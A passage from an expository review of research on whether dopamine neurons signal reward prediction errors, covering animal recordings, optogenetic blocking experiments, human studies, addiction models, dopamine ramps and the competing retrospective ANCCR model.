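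The subtracted signal comes at least partly from neighbouring neurons that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* describes recordings by Cohen and colleagues (2012), in which these GABA neurons stayed active between a cue and its reward. Their activity rose with the size of the expected reward and was the same whether or not the reward arrived, so it resembled the expectation rather than the error. Eshel and colleagues used light to control the GABA neurons. Exciting them reduced the dopamine neurons' response to reward, while inhibiting them increased the response to an expected reward, as if the mouse had expected less.

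The lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain, appears to send negative reward signals to dopamine neurons. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2007), in *Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons*, recorded from this structure while monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. In some blocks of trials only the left target earned juice, and in others only the right one did.

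Neurons in the habenula fired more when the target meant no juice and less when it meant juice, while dopamine neurons did the opposite. When the target meant no juice, the habenula neurons' firing rose before the dopamine neurons' firing fell. Weak electrical stimulation of the habenula also strongly inhibited the dopamine neurons. These two results make the habenula a likely cause of the pauses in dopamine neurons' firing. Later work traced a route from the habenula to the dopamine neurons through a group of inhibitory neurons.

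But the habenula isn't the only source of negative signals. Tian and Uchida (2015) destroyed it in mice (*Habenula lesions reveal that multiple mechanisms underlie dopamine prediction errors*). Dopamine neurons then paused much less when an expected reward didn't arrive, but they still reduced their firing after an unpleasant puff of air.

A minority of dopamine neurons may respond in the opposite direction. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* found neurons in rats that fired more when an expected reward didn't come and less when an unexpected one arrived. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also rose when an expected reward didn't come, and the larger the rise, the more actively the rats switched to seeking the next reward. A rise in dopamine therefore doesn't always mean that an outcome was better than expected.

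### Neurons with different reversal points

In Schultz and colleagues' original model, dopamine neurons broadcast a single number, the difference between the reward and its average expected value. Uchida's laboratory had found that neighbouring dopamine neurons in mice respond very similarly. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) re-examined the laboratory's recordings and found an orderly pattern in the remaining differences between neurons.

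The mice had received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, Dabney and colleagues estimated the reversal point, the amount of water that left its firing unchanged. The reversal points differed consistently between neurons. A neuron with a high reversal point in half of the trials tended to have a high one in the other half. If every neuron used the same average expectation, all the reversal points should be equal apart from measurement noise. Because they differed, a medium amount of water raised the firing of some neurons and lowered that of others at the same time.

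Unequal learning rates would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, two learners with opposite weights came to expect 7.5 and 2.5 from the same rewards, so a reward of 5 was worse than expected for one and better for the other. Together, many such learners would store information about the range of possible rewards, including how often large ones occur, rather than only the average.

The theory also predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points, and Dabney and colleagues found this relationship. They also used the neurons' responses to reconstruct the distribution of rewards that the mice had received, and the result resembled the real distribution. But the theory requires each neuron's error to train its own prediction, at least approximately. If all the errors mixed together in the striatum, the separate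 expectations would merge into one. The recordings don't trace where each neuron's signal goes, so they don't test this requirement.

In 2025, two papers in *Nature* extended the idea from the size of rewards to their timing. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount later rewards at different rates. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in a second task, so the rate seems to be a lasting property of the neuron.

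A mix of discount factors carries information that a single factor loses. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 one step away and a reward of 10 two steps away have the same value, because 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A learner that stores only that value can't tell the two rewards apart. With a factor of 0.5, their values are 4.5 and 2.5. A brain with some neurons that use each factor could work out that the second reward is larger but later.

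Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. Dopamine neurons in their mice differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in how they responded to different amounts of reward. From only 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue, the researchers could reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely to come and when. The predicted times correlated with when the mice began to act in anticipation of the reward, which suggests that the mice used similar information.

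In a third *Nature* paper from 2025, *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues found neurons in the mouse striatum whose activity reflected how variable a reward was, separately from its average. Destroying the striatum's dopamine inputs disorganised the information about variability but left the information about the average intact. This supports a link between dopamine and how the brain represents the range of possible rewards, though a lasting loss of dopamine is a much cruder change than the loss of a brief error signal.

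Each neuron can still signal a prediction error by comparing a reward with an expectation, but the expectation differs between neurons. When the learner that expects 10 on average gets 6, dopamine might fall overall even though some of its neurons fire faster.

### Recordings from people

Some of the most direct human evidence comes from *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards* (Zaghloul, Blanco and colleagues, 2009). They recorded neurons in patients with Parkinson's disease during surgery to implant electrodes for treatment. The patients chose between two decks of cards with different odds of winning. Neurons that looked like dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses, but their firing did not differ between expected wins and expected losses. This fits the results from monkeys, but the sample was small and the patients had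 a disease that kills dopamine neurons.

Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, used voltammetry to measure dopamine itself in 17 Parkinson's patients who were playing an investment game. On each turn, a patient bet part of a sum of money on a market, which then rose or fell. Changes in dopamine reflected a combination of the ordinary prediction error and a counterfactual error, meaning how much better or worse the outcome would have been with a different bet.

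Suppose a patient has 100 and bets 10, and the market rises by 10%. The patient gains 1 but would have gained 10 by betting everything. After large bets, better-than-expected outcomes raised dopamine, as the standard account predicts. After small bets the pattern reversed, so a rising market lowered dopamine even though the patient had made money. The study measured dopamine and not feelings, so it can't show whether the patients felt regret. Kishida and colleagues couldn't tell whether ordinary dopamine neurons combine the two errors or a separate group of neurons adds the second one. Few of the animal experiments could have detected such an effect, because the animals usually had no way to know what another choice would have earned.

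Later measurements by the same research group were closer to the standard account. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Subsecond fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors in humans*, used a task in which patients learned which options won or lost money. Dopamine levels tracked both reward and punishment prediction errors, but at different times after the outcome.

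In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials from the human nucleus accumbens*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) recorded from six epilepsy patients as they accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. Whether the patient had won or lost explained the electrical signal after the outcome better than the prediction error did. An initial analysis had suggested that the signal followed the prediction error in all six patients. The two are easy to confuse because wins usually bring positive errors and losses negative ones. The result doesn't directly contradict the dopamine measurements, since these electrodes mostly pick up the combined effect of many inputs to the region, of which dopamine is only one.

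By contrast, Hart reports that Rutledge and colleagues scanned the same region in 2010 and showed that blood-oxygen signals from the human nucleus accumbens met Caplin and Dean's three conditions. But Hart also notes that nobody fully understands how these signals relate to dopamine. The scans therefore show that the region carries something equivalent to a prediction error, but not that dopamine produces it.

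Electrodes on the scalp are even farther from the dopamine neurons. About a quarter of a second after people learn the result of a gamble, the voltage over the front and middle of the head is more negative for bad outcomes than for good ones. Researchers call this difference the feedback-related negativity or, when they focus on the response to good outcomes, the reward positivity. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The neural basis of human error processing*, proposed that the difference appears when a dopamine error signal reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps control actions.

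Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) challenged this view in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*. Their volunteers could win money in one session and receive a painful stimulus in another. An unexpected failure to win made the voltage more negative, as the theory predicts. Unexpectedly escaping the pain also made it more negative, although the theory predicts the opposite effect when an outcome is better than expected. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the signal depends on whether something important happens or fails to happen, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

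Heydari and Holroyd (2016) got a different result in *Reward positivity: Reward prediction error or salience prediction error?* Their volunteers moved through a virtual maze and saw a symbol. In one condition it indicated whether they would get money, and in the other whether they would get a small shock. The voltage was more positive when the symbol meant no shock, as a reward prediction error requires, though this response seemed to come later than the one to money. The results might differ because these volunteers saw a symbol in both conditions, whereas a painful stimulus is a strong physical event that can produce its own response on the scalp.

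*A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs using great grand averages* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) combined published traces of scalp voltage, because researchers had measured the signal in so many different ways. The size and probability of a reward both affected the signal in the way a prediction error should. But across much of the trace, the voltage also varied with how surprising an outcome was, regardless of whether it was good or bad. The signal probably mixes prediction error and surprise, which are hard to separate in experiments that use only wins and missed wins.

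## Experiments that switch dopamine on or off

Recordings show that many dopamine neurons respond much like a prediction error, but an animal might learn from some other signal that rises and falls with dopamine. Researchers can test this by changing dopamine directly while keeping the reward and the animal's expectation the same. If the animal then learns something different, dopamine must have contributed.

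Optogenetics lets researchers control chosen neurons with light. They use a virus to give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Light from a thin fibre in the brain then makes those neurons fire or stops them from firing, depending on the protein.

Earlier experiments used drugs to raise or lower dopamine, but drugs act for far longer than a burst or a pause lasts.

### Extra dopamine with an expected reward

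In the best-known of these experiments, described in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tried to undo the blocking effect that Kamin had found. Rats learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Because they fully expected the sugar water, they should have had almost no prediction error and learned little about the light. Steinberg and colleagues first confirmed in other rats that this procedure produces blocking.

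During those four days, a laser made the dopamine neurons of one group fire for a second each time the rats got sugar water. There were two control groups:

- Rats without the gene that lets the virus work in dopamine neurons got the same laser pulses at the same moments. If the pulses affected learning through heat or distraction, they should have done so in these rats too.
- Rats with working light-sensitive neurons got the stimulation between trials. If extra dopamine improved learning whenever it came, these rats should also have learned about the light.

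The next day, all the rats saw the light alone, with no sugar water and no stimulation. On the first trial, the rats that had received dopamine stimulation with their sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group. They had learned about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked.

Averaged over all three test trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the earlier check without stimulation, blocking had been clear in the three-trial average but not on the first trial, so the strength of the evidence depends on which trials one counts. But Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, later got the same result with a different design. Each of their 15 rats learned about two added cues, one with stimulation during the food and the other with stimulation between trials. The rats later responded more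 to the first cue, and about as much as to a cue that had not been blocked.

Steinberg and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward gets worse. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then gave them plain water instead. Control rats soon went to the port less. When the researchers made other rats' dopamine neurons fire as they got the water, those rats kept going to the port much more than the controls did. In terms of the opening example, the rats expected 10 and got less, but the added dopamine offset some or all of the negative error.

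The next day, the rats got plain water without stimulation. The previously stimulated rats still went to the port sooner after the sound, although they no longer spent more time there. When the experimenters gave no liquid, stimulation again kept the rats responding, and this time both effects lasted into the next day.

Stimulation didn't keep the animals responding at their original level when the reward disappeared. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may not have fully made up for the natural fall in dopamine, or that other brain circuits were suppressing the behaviour.

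These results could also mean that the stimulation acted as an extra reward. If the sugar water was worth 10 and the stimulation added 4, the rats received 14 when they expected 10, and the error of +4 could have come from anywhere in the brain. The rats also poked their noses into a hole to get the laser pulses, as you would expect if the pulses were rewarding.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine made the sugar water itself more valuable by giving rats two flavours they liked equally and pairing only one with stimulation. After eight training sessions, the rats still showed no preference. This makes it less likely that stimulation made the drink more valuable, but the rats could still have treated the stimulation as a separate reward.

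### Silencing dopamine during an unchanged reward

If dopamine signals both positive and negative prediction errors, a pause in firing should teach an animal to expect less reward. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a modified overexpectation task. They briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons as they delivered a reward, and the rats later responded less to the cue that had preceded it. The reward hadn't changed, but the rats behaved as though it had been worse than expected. Dudhabhate and Costa cite this experiment and a later one by the same team as evidence that silencing dopamine neurons can mimic a negative prediction error.

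Suppose a rat expects a reward of 10 and gets it, but the silencing changes its error from 0 to −4. With a learning rate of 0.2, its expectation drops to 9.2. If the silencing lowers the error by 4 on every trial, the expectation keeps falling until it reaches 6, where the natural error of +4 cancels the artificial −4. Cutting the reward to 6 without any silencing would lead to the same expectation.

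A rat might also respond less because silencing reduced its attention to the cue. Chang and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by testing whether a cue paired with silencing became a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that predicts less reward than the animal would otherwise expect. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, such a cue has a negative value. If its value is −4 and it is shown with a cue whose value is 10, the total prediction falls to 6. If food later follows the inhibitor, the inhibitor's value must rise from −4 to 0 before it can begin to predict food.

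The cue passed both of the usual tests. It reduced responding when it appeared with a food cue, and rats were slow to learn that it now meant food. Neither ignoring the cue nor being distracted by it would explain both results. A rat that ignored the cue would also learn slowly, but the cue wouldn't reduce its response to another cue. A distracting cue might reduce that response, but the rat should then learn about it at least as quickly as usual.

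One longer, gradual period of silencing did not turn a cue into an inhibitor. The rats seem to have learned from a sudden drop in dopamine, which is what a missing reward normally causes, rather than from the total amount of dopamine lost.

### Dopamine when a cue appears

The dopamine burst that follows a trained cue could be a prediction error, as in temporal-difference learning, or it could be the prediction itself, a signal that food is coming. The size of the burst hardly distinguishes the two. When a cue worth 9 appears without warning, the prediction is 9 and the error is about 8.

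Etienne Maes and colleagues investigated this in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (2020). (This is not the Maes team that failed to find blocking 15 times.) Rats first learned that a cue, A, meant food. The researchers then presented two new cues, C and D, each followed by A but no food, as in Pavlov's second-order conditioning experiment with the black square.

On trials with C, Maes and colleagues silenced the dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around when A appeared. For D, they silenced the neurons later, between trials. The rats afterwards responded less to C than to D, so the dopamine burst at A had helped them learn about the cue before it.

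Either theory can explain this result. If the burst is an error, silencing it removes the signal that would have raised C's value. If the burst is a prediction, silencing it removes the information that A predicts food, so moving from C to A no longer looks like an improvement.

Maes and colleagues distinguished between the two theories with a blocking test in the same rats. They presented A together with a new cue, X, followed by food, and silenced the dopamine neurons as A came on. If the burst at A were the prediction, removing it should have made the food surprising, and the rats should have learned about X. If the burst were an error, the rats should still have expected the food and learned little about X.

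| What the burst at cue A does | Effect of silencing it on learning about C | Effect of silencing it on learning about X |
|---|---|---|
| Signals an error | Less learning | X stays blocked |
| Carries the prediction | Less learning | The rats learn about X |
| What Maes and colleagues found | Less learning | X stayed blocked |

The same kind of silencing reduced learning about C in the same animals, so the blocking result probably wasn't due to a failure of the silencing. The difference between C and D was modest in these 16 rats, and its significance (p = 0.03) came from a one-sided test, but it appeared again in a second group. Earlier experiments had found that silencing of similar length could prevent learning from positive errors without teaching animals to expect less. The weaker response to C therefore probably came from a missing positive error rather than an artificial negative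 one.

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* describes an experiment in which mice saw a picture, chose left or right, and got water for correct choices. Dopamine activity reflected the expected reward when the picture appeared and the prediction error when the outcome came. When researchers used light to alter dopamine activity, learning depended on the signal at the outcome, not the one at the picture.

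The two experiments may be consistent if an error teaches an animal about what came just before it. In the experiment by Maes and colleagues, C came before A, so an error at A could change what the rats expected from C. In the mouse experiment, no informative cue came before the picture, so changing dopamine when the picture appeared gave the mice little to learn. When the water arrived, the mice had just made a choice, and an error could change how likely they were to repeat it.

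### Raising and lowering dopamine in people

Researchers can't normally use optogenetics in healthy people, so Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues used drugs in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (2006). Thirteen people took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and another thirteen took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. A separate group of thirteen took a placebo in an initial study.

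The volunteers repeatedly chose between two symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won £1 on 80% of trials and the worse one on 20%. Another pair worked the same way but with losses, and a third involved no money. The volunteers had to learn from the results which symbol was better.

People on L-DOPA won an average of £66.70, compared with £61 on haloperidol. Their losses did not differ significantly, at £26.70 and £28.90. Brain scans showed that on trials where people could win money, the striatum's responses to positive and negative errors were larger under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. On trials where people could lose money, the responses did not differ significantly between the drugs.

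Pessiglione and colleagues then asked whether this change in the brain's response was large enough to explain the volunteers' choices. Measured against the striatum's response to winning £1 on placebo, £1 counted as £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. When they put these amounts into a standard learning model and changed nothing else, the model closely reproduced the choices of both groups.

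After enough learning, the model's values for the two symbols would be 80% and 20% of the apparent size of the reward, so they would differ by 60% of it, or about 77 pence under L-DOPA and 43 pence under haloperidol. Under the softmax rule, a larger difference makes people choose the better symbol more often.

This model changes the apparent size of the reward before it subtracts the expectation. A drug that instead multiplied the whole error by 1.29 would make people learn faster, but they would eventually expect the same 80 pence and 20 pence as before. The experiment shows that dopamine affects learning from gains, but its model doesn't show that the drugs acted only on an error signal. Pessiglione and colleagues also say they don't know how the drugs affected brief bursts of dopamine as opposed to its background level, or which types of receptor were involved.

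### A signal that expectation cannot cancel

An ordinary reward stops producing prediction errors once the learner expects it. In 2004, A. David Redish proposed that cocaine and some other addictive drugs keep producing them because they raise dopamine directly. In his model, the brain still receives a signal that the outcome was better than expected, however strongly the user expects the drug.

If the drug simply added 4 to the error, this wouldn't happen. Suppose taking the drug also brings an ordinary reward of 10. The error is then 10 + 4 − V, where V is the expected value, and it reaches zero when V is 14. The drug would work like a larger reward. Redish therefore gave the error a minimum, so that it could never fall below the drug's own contribution:

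error = the larger of (10 + 4 − V) and 4

| Expected value (V) | Error if the drug adds 4 | Error in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | +14 |
| 10 | +4 | +4 |
| 14 | 0 | +4 |
| 20 | −6 | +4 |

With a learning rate of 0.2, the expected value in Redish's model rises by 0.8 each time the person takes the drug, without limit. This could explain why someone with an addiction gives up more and more to obtain a drug, even if it brings no more pleasure than before. In *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, Keiflin and Janak (2015) call the prediction-error hypothesis a compelling framework for understanding dopamine's role in both addiction and ordinary learning.

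The model also predicts that blocking fails with cocaine. Suppose a rat has learned that a sound means cocaine, and the experimenter adds a light. If cocaine still produces an error of +4, the light gains 0.8 in value on every trial and reaches 6.4 after eight. With an ordinary reward that the rat fully expects, the light would gain nothing.

Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found blocking. A cue that the rats first met alongside an established cocaine cue became a weaker reinforcer than it did in rats without the earlier training. This result seems to contradict Redish's original model, which implies that cocaine produces an error that always teaches an animal about every cue present.

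The result doesn't completely rule out an error that expectation can't cancel. If rats stop attending to the added cue, as Mackintosh's theory predicts, they could learn little about it even if cocaine kept producing a positive error. Panlilio's finding counts against Redish's error combined with a rule that rats use the error to learn about every cue present.

Usypchuk and colleagues ran a similar test using light instead of a drug. In their second experiment, 36 rats in four groups first learned that a cue predicted food, then received food after that cue and a new one were presented together. In the most important group, the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons during the food in both stages. If the stimulation were an extra reward, the rats should have come to expect it in the first stage, which should have blocked learning about the new cue in the second.

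The rats learned about the new cue anyway, responding to it about as much as to an unblocked control cue. The new cue was blocked in the other three groups: one that lacked the light-sensitive protein, one that got the stimulation between trials, and one that got it with the control cue's food during the second stage. The last group didn't respond more to the control cue than the other groups did, which suggests that stimulation hadn't made the food more rewarding.

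Usypchuk and colleagues consider the question settled in favour of prediction error, at least in this kind of task, but the result seems to support a narrower conclusion. If stimulation added a fixed amount to the natural error, it would also stop producing learning once the rats' expectation had risen far enough, because the natural error would become negative and cancel the added amount. The stimulation must either have overridden that cancellation or not have raised the rats' expectation enough to trigger it. A strong laser might override it by making neurons fire when they would otherwise pause.

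This is consistent with part of Redish's idea, that expectation may not be able to cancel the signal if something forces dopamine neurons to fire. Cocaine may not do this, though. It mainly slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released, so its effect still depends partly on how much they fire. The effect also lasts for minutes, so it doesn't closely resemble a burst. Dudhabhate and Costa note that researchers still debate whether unlimited prediction errors explain addiction at all.

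### Artificial bursts and natural ones

The stimulation in these experiments may be much stronger than dopamine neurons' natural activity. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) report in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* that natural bursts last only about 200 milliseconds. The stimulation lasted five times as long in Steinberg's blocking experiment and fifteen times as long in the tests with plain water or no reward. Stimulation also activates many neurons together, although some would normally respond differently to the same reward.

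Kim and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in mice with light pulses designed to match the neurons' natural burst, and found that this was enough to reinforce an action. Reinforcement therefore does not require long stimulation. But getting a mouse to repeat an action is a less specific test for a prediction error than undoing blocking, because an extra reward would also make the mouse repeat the action.

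Researchers also disagree about what animals learn from the stimulation. Saunders, Richard and colleagues found that pairing a cue with stimulation, without any outside reward, made animals respond to the cue. But in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues paired with stimulation gained no value of their own, and rats instead linked them to the events that followed.

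Schultz recounts that rats kept pressing a lever for electrical stimulation of their own brains, which gave rise to the idea of "pleasure centers", and that mice avoid a chamber where experimenters indirectly inhibit their dopamine neurons. These results don't establish that a burst feels good or a pause feels bad, because a learning signal that made these actions more or less likely would produce the same behaviour without any pleasure or displeasure.

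L-DOPA and haloperidol changed how much the human volunteers won, but Pessiglione and colleagues found no significant effect of either drug on the volunteers' ratings of their mood, feelings and sensations. With only 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. The volunteers gave these ratings at the end of the experiment, so a brief lift in mood after each unexpected win could have gone unnoticed.

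## Findings that challenge the prediction-error account of dopamine

Artificial bursts and pauses of dopamine change what animals learn, but dopamine might normally signal something other than a temporal-difference error. Several other signals would rise after an unexpected reward and dip when an expected one is missing. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly behaves as the theory predicts in tasks that a simple temporal-difference learner could solve, and that the theory's limits appear in more demanding tasks.

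### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

In 2013, Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbed steadily as rats ran through a maze towards a reward they fully expected. Earlier experiments had hinted at such ramps. *Tamping Ramping* describes one by Roitman and colleagues, in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water after a cue and dopamine began to rise shortly before the press. The rats pressed within five seconds on 83% of trials, so the rise could have been part of the response to the cue, but it also appeared when they waited longer.

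Ramps challenge the standard theory because a well-trained learner should have no errors on the way to an expected reward. In the earlier example with a light, a delay and a reward, the error was +8.1 at the light and zero afterwards, while the value rose from 9 to 10. A ramp looks more like value than error. Some researchers therefore proposed that dopamine signals value or motivation, which would keep the animal working toward the reward.

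Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the theory can produce ramps if value climbs steeply enough near the goal. Suppose a rat passes through four places with values of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The errors on its three moves are 0.7, 1.5 and 4, which form a ramp. But a learner would normally use these errors to correct its values until the errors disappeared, so this explanation also requires something that keeps the values wrong, such as a distorted sense of distance that learning can't undo.

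*The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* describes a 2020 experiment in which H. R. Kim and colleagues separated value from error by using virtual reality to teleport mice and change how fast they moved. If a mouse jumps from a place worth 3 to a place worth 10, a value signal should rise from 3 to 10 and stay there, but an error signal should spike to 0.9 × 10 − 3 = +6 and then drop. Moving the mouse faster should also raise an error signal, because value changes more quickly, but it should barely affect a value signal, because the value of each place stays about the same. Dopamine behaved like an error signal in both tests.

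*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reached the same conclusion from another navigation task. The ramps developed with learning, depended on the animals' engagement in the task, and were associated with better performance on the next trial. A motivation signal would also depend on engagement, but the improvement on the next trial is what we would expect from a teaching signal.

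Researchers still disagree about when ramps occur. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (Collins, Greenfield and colleagues, 2016) found that as rats learned a sequence of actions, the rise in dopamine started earlier and earlier in the sequence. Eventually only a brief response to the first, unexpected sign of reward remained, as in temporal-difference learning. But *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* found that ramps stayed stable over 14 days of training and occurred only in animals that had to act for their reward.

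Dopamine ramps also depend on the time between trials. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, with either a short or a long wait before the next run. Ramps appeared only when the wait was short. The mice ran about equally fast before the reward in both conditions, so a difference in motivation is unlikely to explain the result.

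### A model that looks back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to the standard theory. A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas the learner in this model waits for something important, such as a reward, and then looks back at what came before it.

These two directions can give very different results. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows it 10 times, and food never comes without the tone. Looking forward from the tone, food follows 10% of the time, whereas looking back from the food, the tone came first every time.

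The model works as follows:

1. When a reward arrives, the learner checks its memory for cues that came shortly before, and updates its estimate of how often each cue precedes a reward.
2. It subtracts how often the cue would have come before any random moment. If a tone precedes 80% of rewards but also 30% of random moments, the difference is 50 percentage points, so the tone may be a cause.
3. It turns the backward estimate into a forward one using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying by the number of rewards per cue. In the example, 100% × 10/100 = 10%.
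4. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, the learner adds "the tone causes food" to its map of causes, and then separately learns how long the delay is.

According to the ANCCR model (pronounced "anchor", short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals whether the current event's causes are worth learning. Rewards qualify from the start, and a cue qualifies once the learner has linked it to a reward. The signal is weaker when the learner already knows a cause of the event, so an expected reward produces less dopamine than a surprising one. In simulations, the model reproduced many results that researchers had taken as evidence for prediction errors, including blocking and overexpectation.

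Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the two theories disagree. They ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the region with the strongest evidence for prediction errors. Five of the tests show the contrast most clearly:

| What happened to the mice | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction | Dopamine or behaviour observed |
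|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random times | The response to sugar starts high and falls slightly | The response rises | It rose in every mouse |
| The delay between cue and reward grew from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| The rewards stopped | The response to the cue fades along with licking | It outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
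| A second cue came before the first cue's reward had arrived | Dopamine falls at the second cue | A weaker rise | A weaker rise |
| Two cues came before a reward, and the researchers silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward | No learning about the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is especially hard for the standard theory to explain, because a reward is most unexpected the first time. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need to learn that sugar was good. The second result conflicts with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 10 is worth 7.3 when it is 3 seconds away but only 3.9 when it is 9 seconds away. The mice did learn the new delay and changed the timing of their licking.

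Some other tests depend on how the learner represents time. Dopamine should fall at the second cue only if the learner restarts its clock at every cue and concludes that the first reward isn't coming. A learner that kept track of both cues would expect two rewards. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, and object that this flexibility makes the theory impossible to falsify. They also found no sign of the error moving gradually back from the reward to the cue, although Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in mice the same year.

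The retrospective model can also explain why silencing dopamine in the earlier second-order conditioning experiment made rats learn less about cue C. In the model, a dopamine burst at cue A prompts the rats to look for causes of A, so without the burst they would be less likely to link A to C.

### Extra rewards with and without a warning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) defended the temporal-difference account with an experiment in 30 mice. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. Water never followed odour B, and on another 40% of trials nothing happened.

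One group of mice then began to get water, without any warning, on 75% of the trials that had been empty. Another group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, always came first. Out of every 100 trials, mice in both groups got water 30 times after A and 30 times without it. A therefore came before half of the water deliveries in both groups, and that proportion gives no reason for the groups to differ.

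Mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine responses to the odour dropped sharply. In the group that got warnings, mice licked as much as before, and their dopamine responses to the odour dropped much less.

Qian and colleagues explain this by the value of the time just before A. The dopamine response to A reflects how much value increases from waiting to smelling A, and unannounced water makes waiting more valuable. Suppose smelling A has a discounted value of 7. Raising the value of waiting from 1 to 4 then reduces the error at A from +6 to +3. Water that comes after odour C raises the value of waiting less, because the water is still a few seconds away when C appears.

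This explanation works well only with the right assumption about what mice believe between trials. A version that assumed perfect timing of the whole interval failed because it predicted a similar drop in both groups. The best version assumed that a mouse grows steadily more confident that the next trial is about to start. The mice's licking supported this assumption, since those in the group with unannounced water stopped licking after odour B and only gradually began again.

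Building such beliefs into the model by hand could look like the flexibility that Jeong and colleagues had criticised. Qian and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and rewards as input and learned from temporal-difference errors. The networks reproduced the main results, and the larger ones developed internal states much like the beliefs in the hand-built model.

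In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as alike, since both came before the same water. If so, the response to A would be protected in the group that got warnings, because an odour still preceded every reward. The original retrospective model couldn't account for the results, but with this assumption it also can, so both theories now depend on assumptions about how mice see the task.

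*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, however, trained rats with two cues that predicted different foods, then also gave them one of the foods without a cue. The rats responded less to the cue for that food, and the retrospective model captured the dopamine changes better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

The 2026 mouse experiments also tested a surprising consequence of looking back from rewards to cues. If an animal updates the link between a cue and a reward only when a reward arrives, presenting the cue alone can't erase that link, but giving rewards without the cue should.

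Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking. A second group also heard A without sugar, but these trials were mixed with ones in which B still led to sugar. When A started to bring sugar again, the first group recovered within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had to learn the tone originally, and 40% of those mice never recovered.

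Another group heard only A, without sugar, for the first five days, and received rewards after B only later. This group was also slow to relearn A, even though the rewards after B came more than two days after it had stopped responding to A. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons during the rewards after B preserved the memory of A.

One possible defense of the prediction-error account is that animals store separate memories for periods with and without reward, and switch between them. A model of this kind explained the results from the first two groups, but it wrongly predicted that the group with separate phases would recover quickly. The results are strong evidence against the models tested, though perhaps not against every combination of prediction errors and multiple memories.

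Jeong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Burwell and colleagues removed the usual dip in dopamine when an expected reward didn't come. If the dip is a negative error, removing it should have slowed the decline in responding, but responding declined faster. The retrospective explanation is that the dip stops animals from linking the cue too strongly with the frustration of a missing reward.

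### How the time between rewards sets the rate of learning

In the standard learning rules, ten trials teach a learner the same amount whether they take ten minutes or ten hours.

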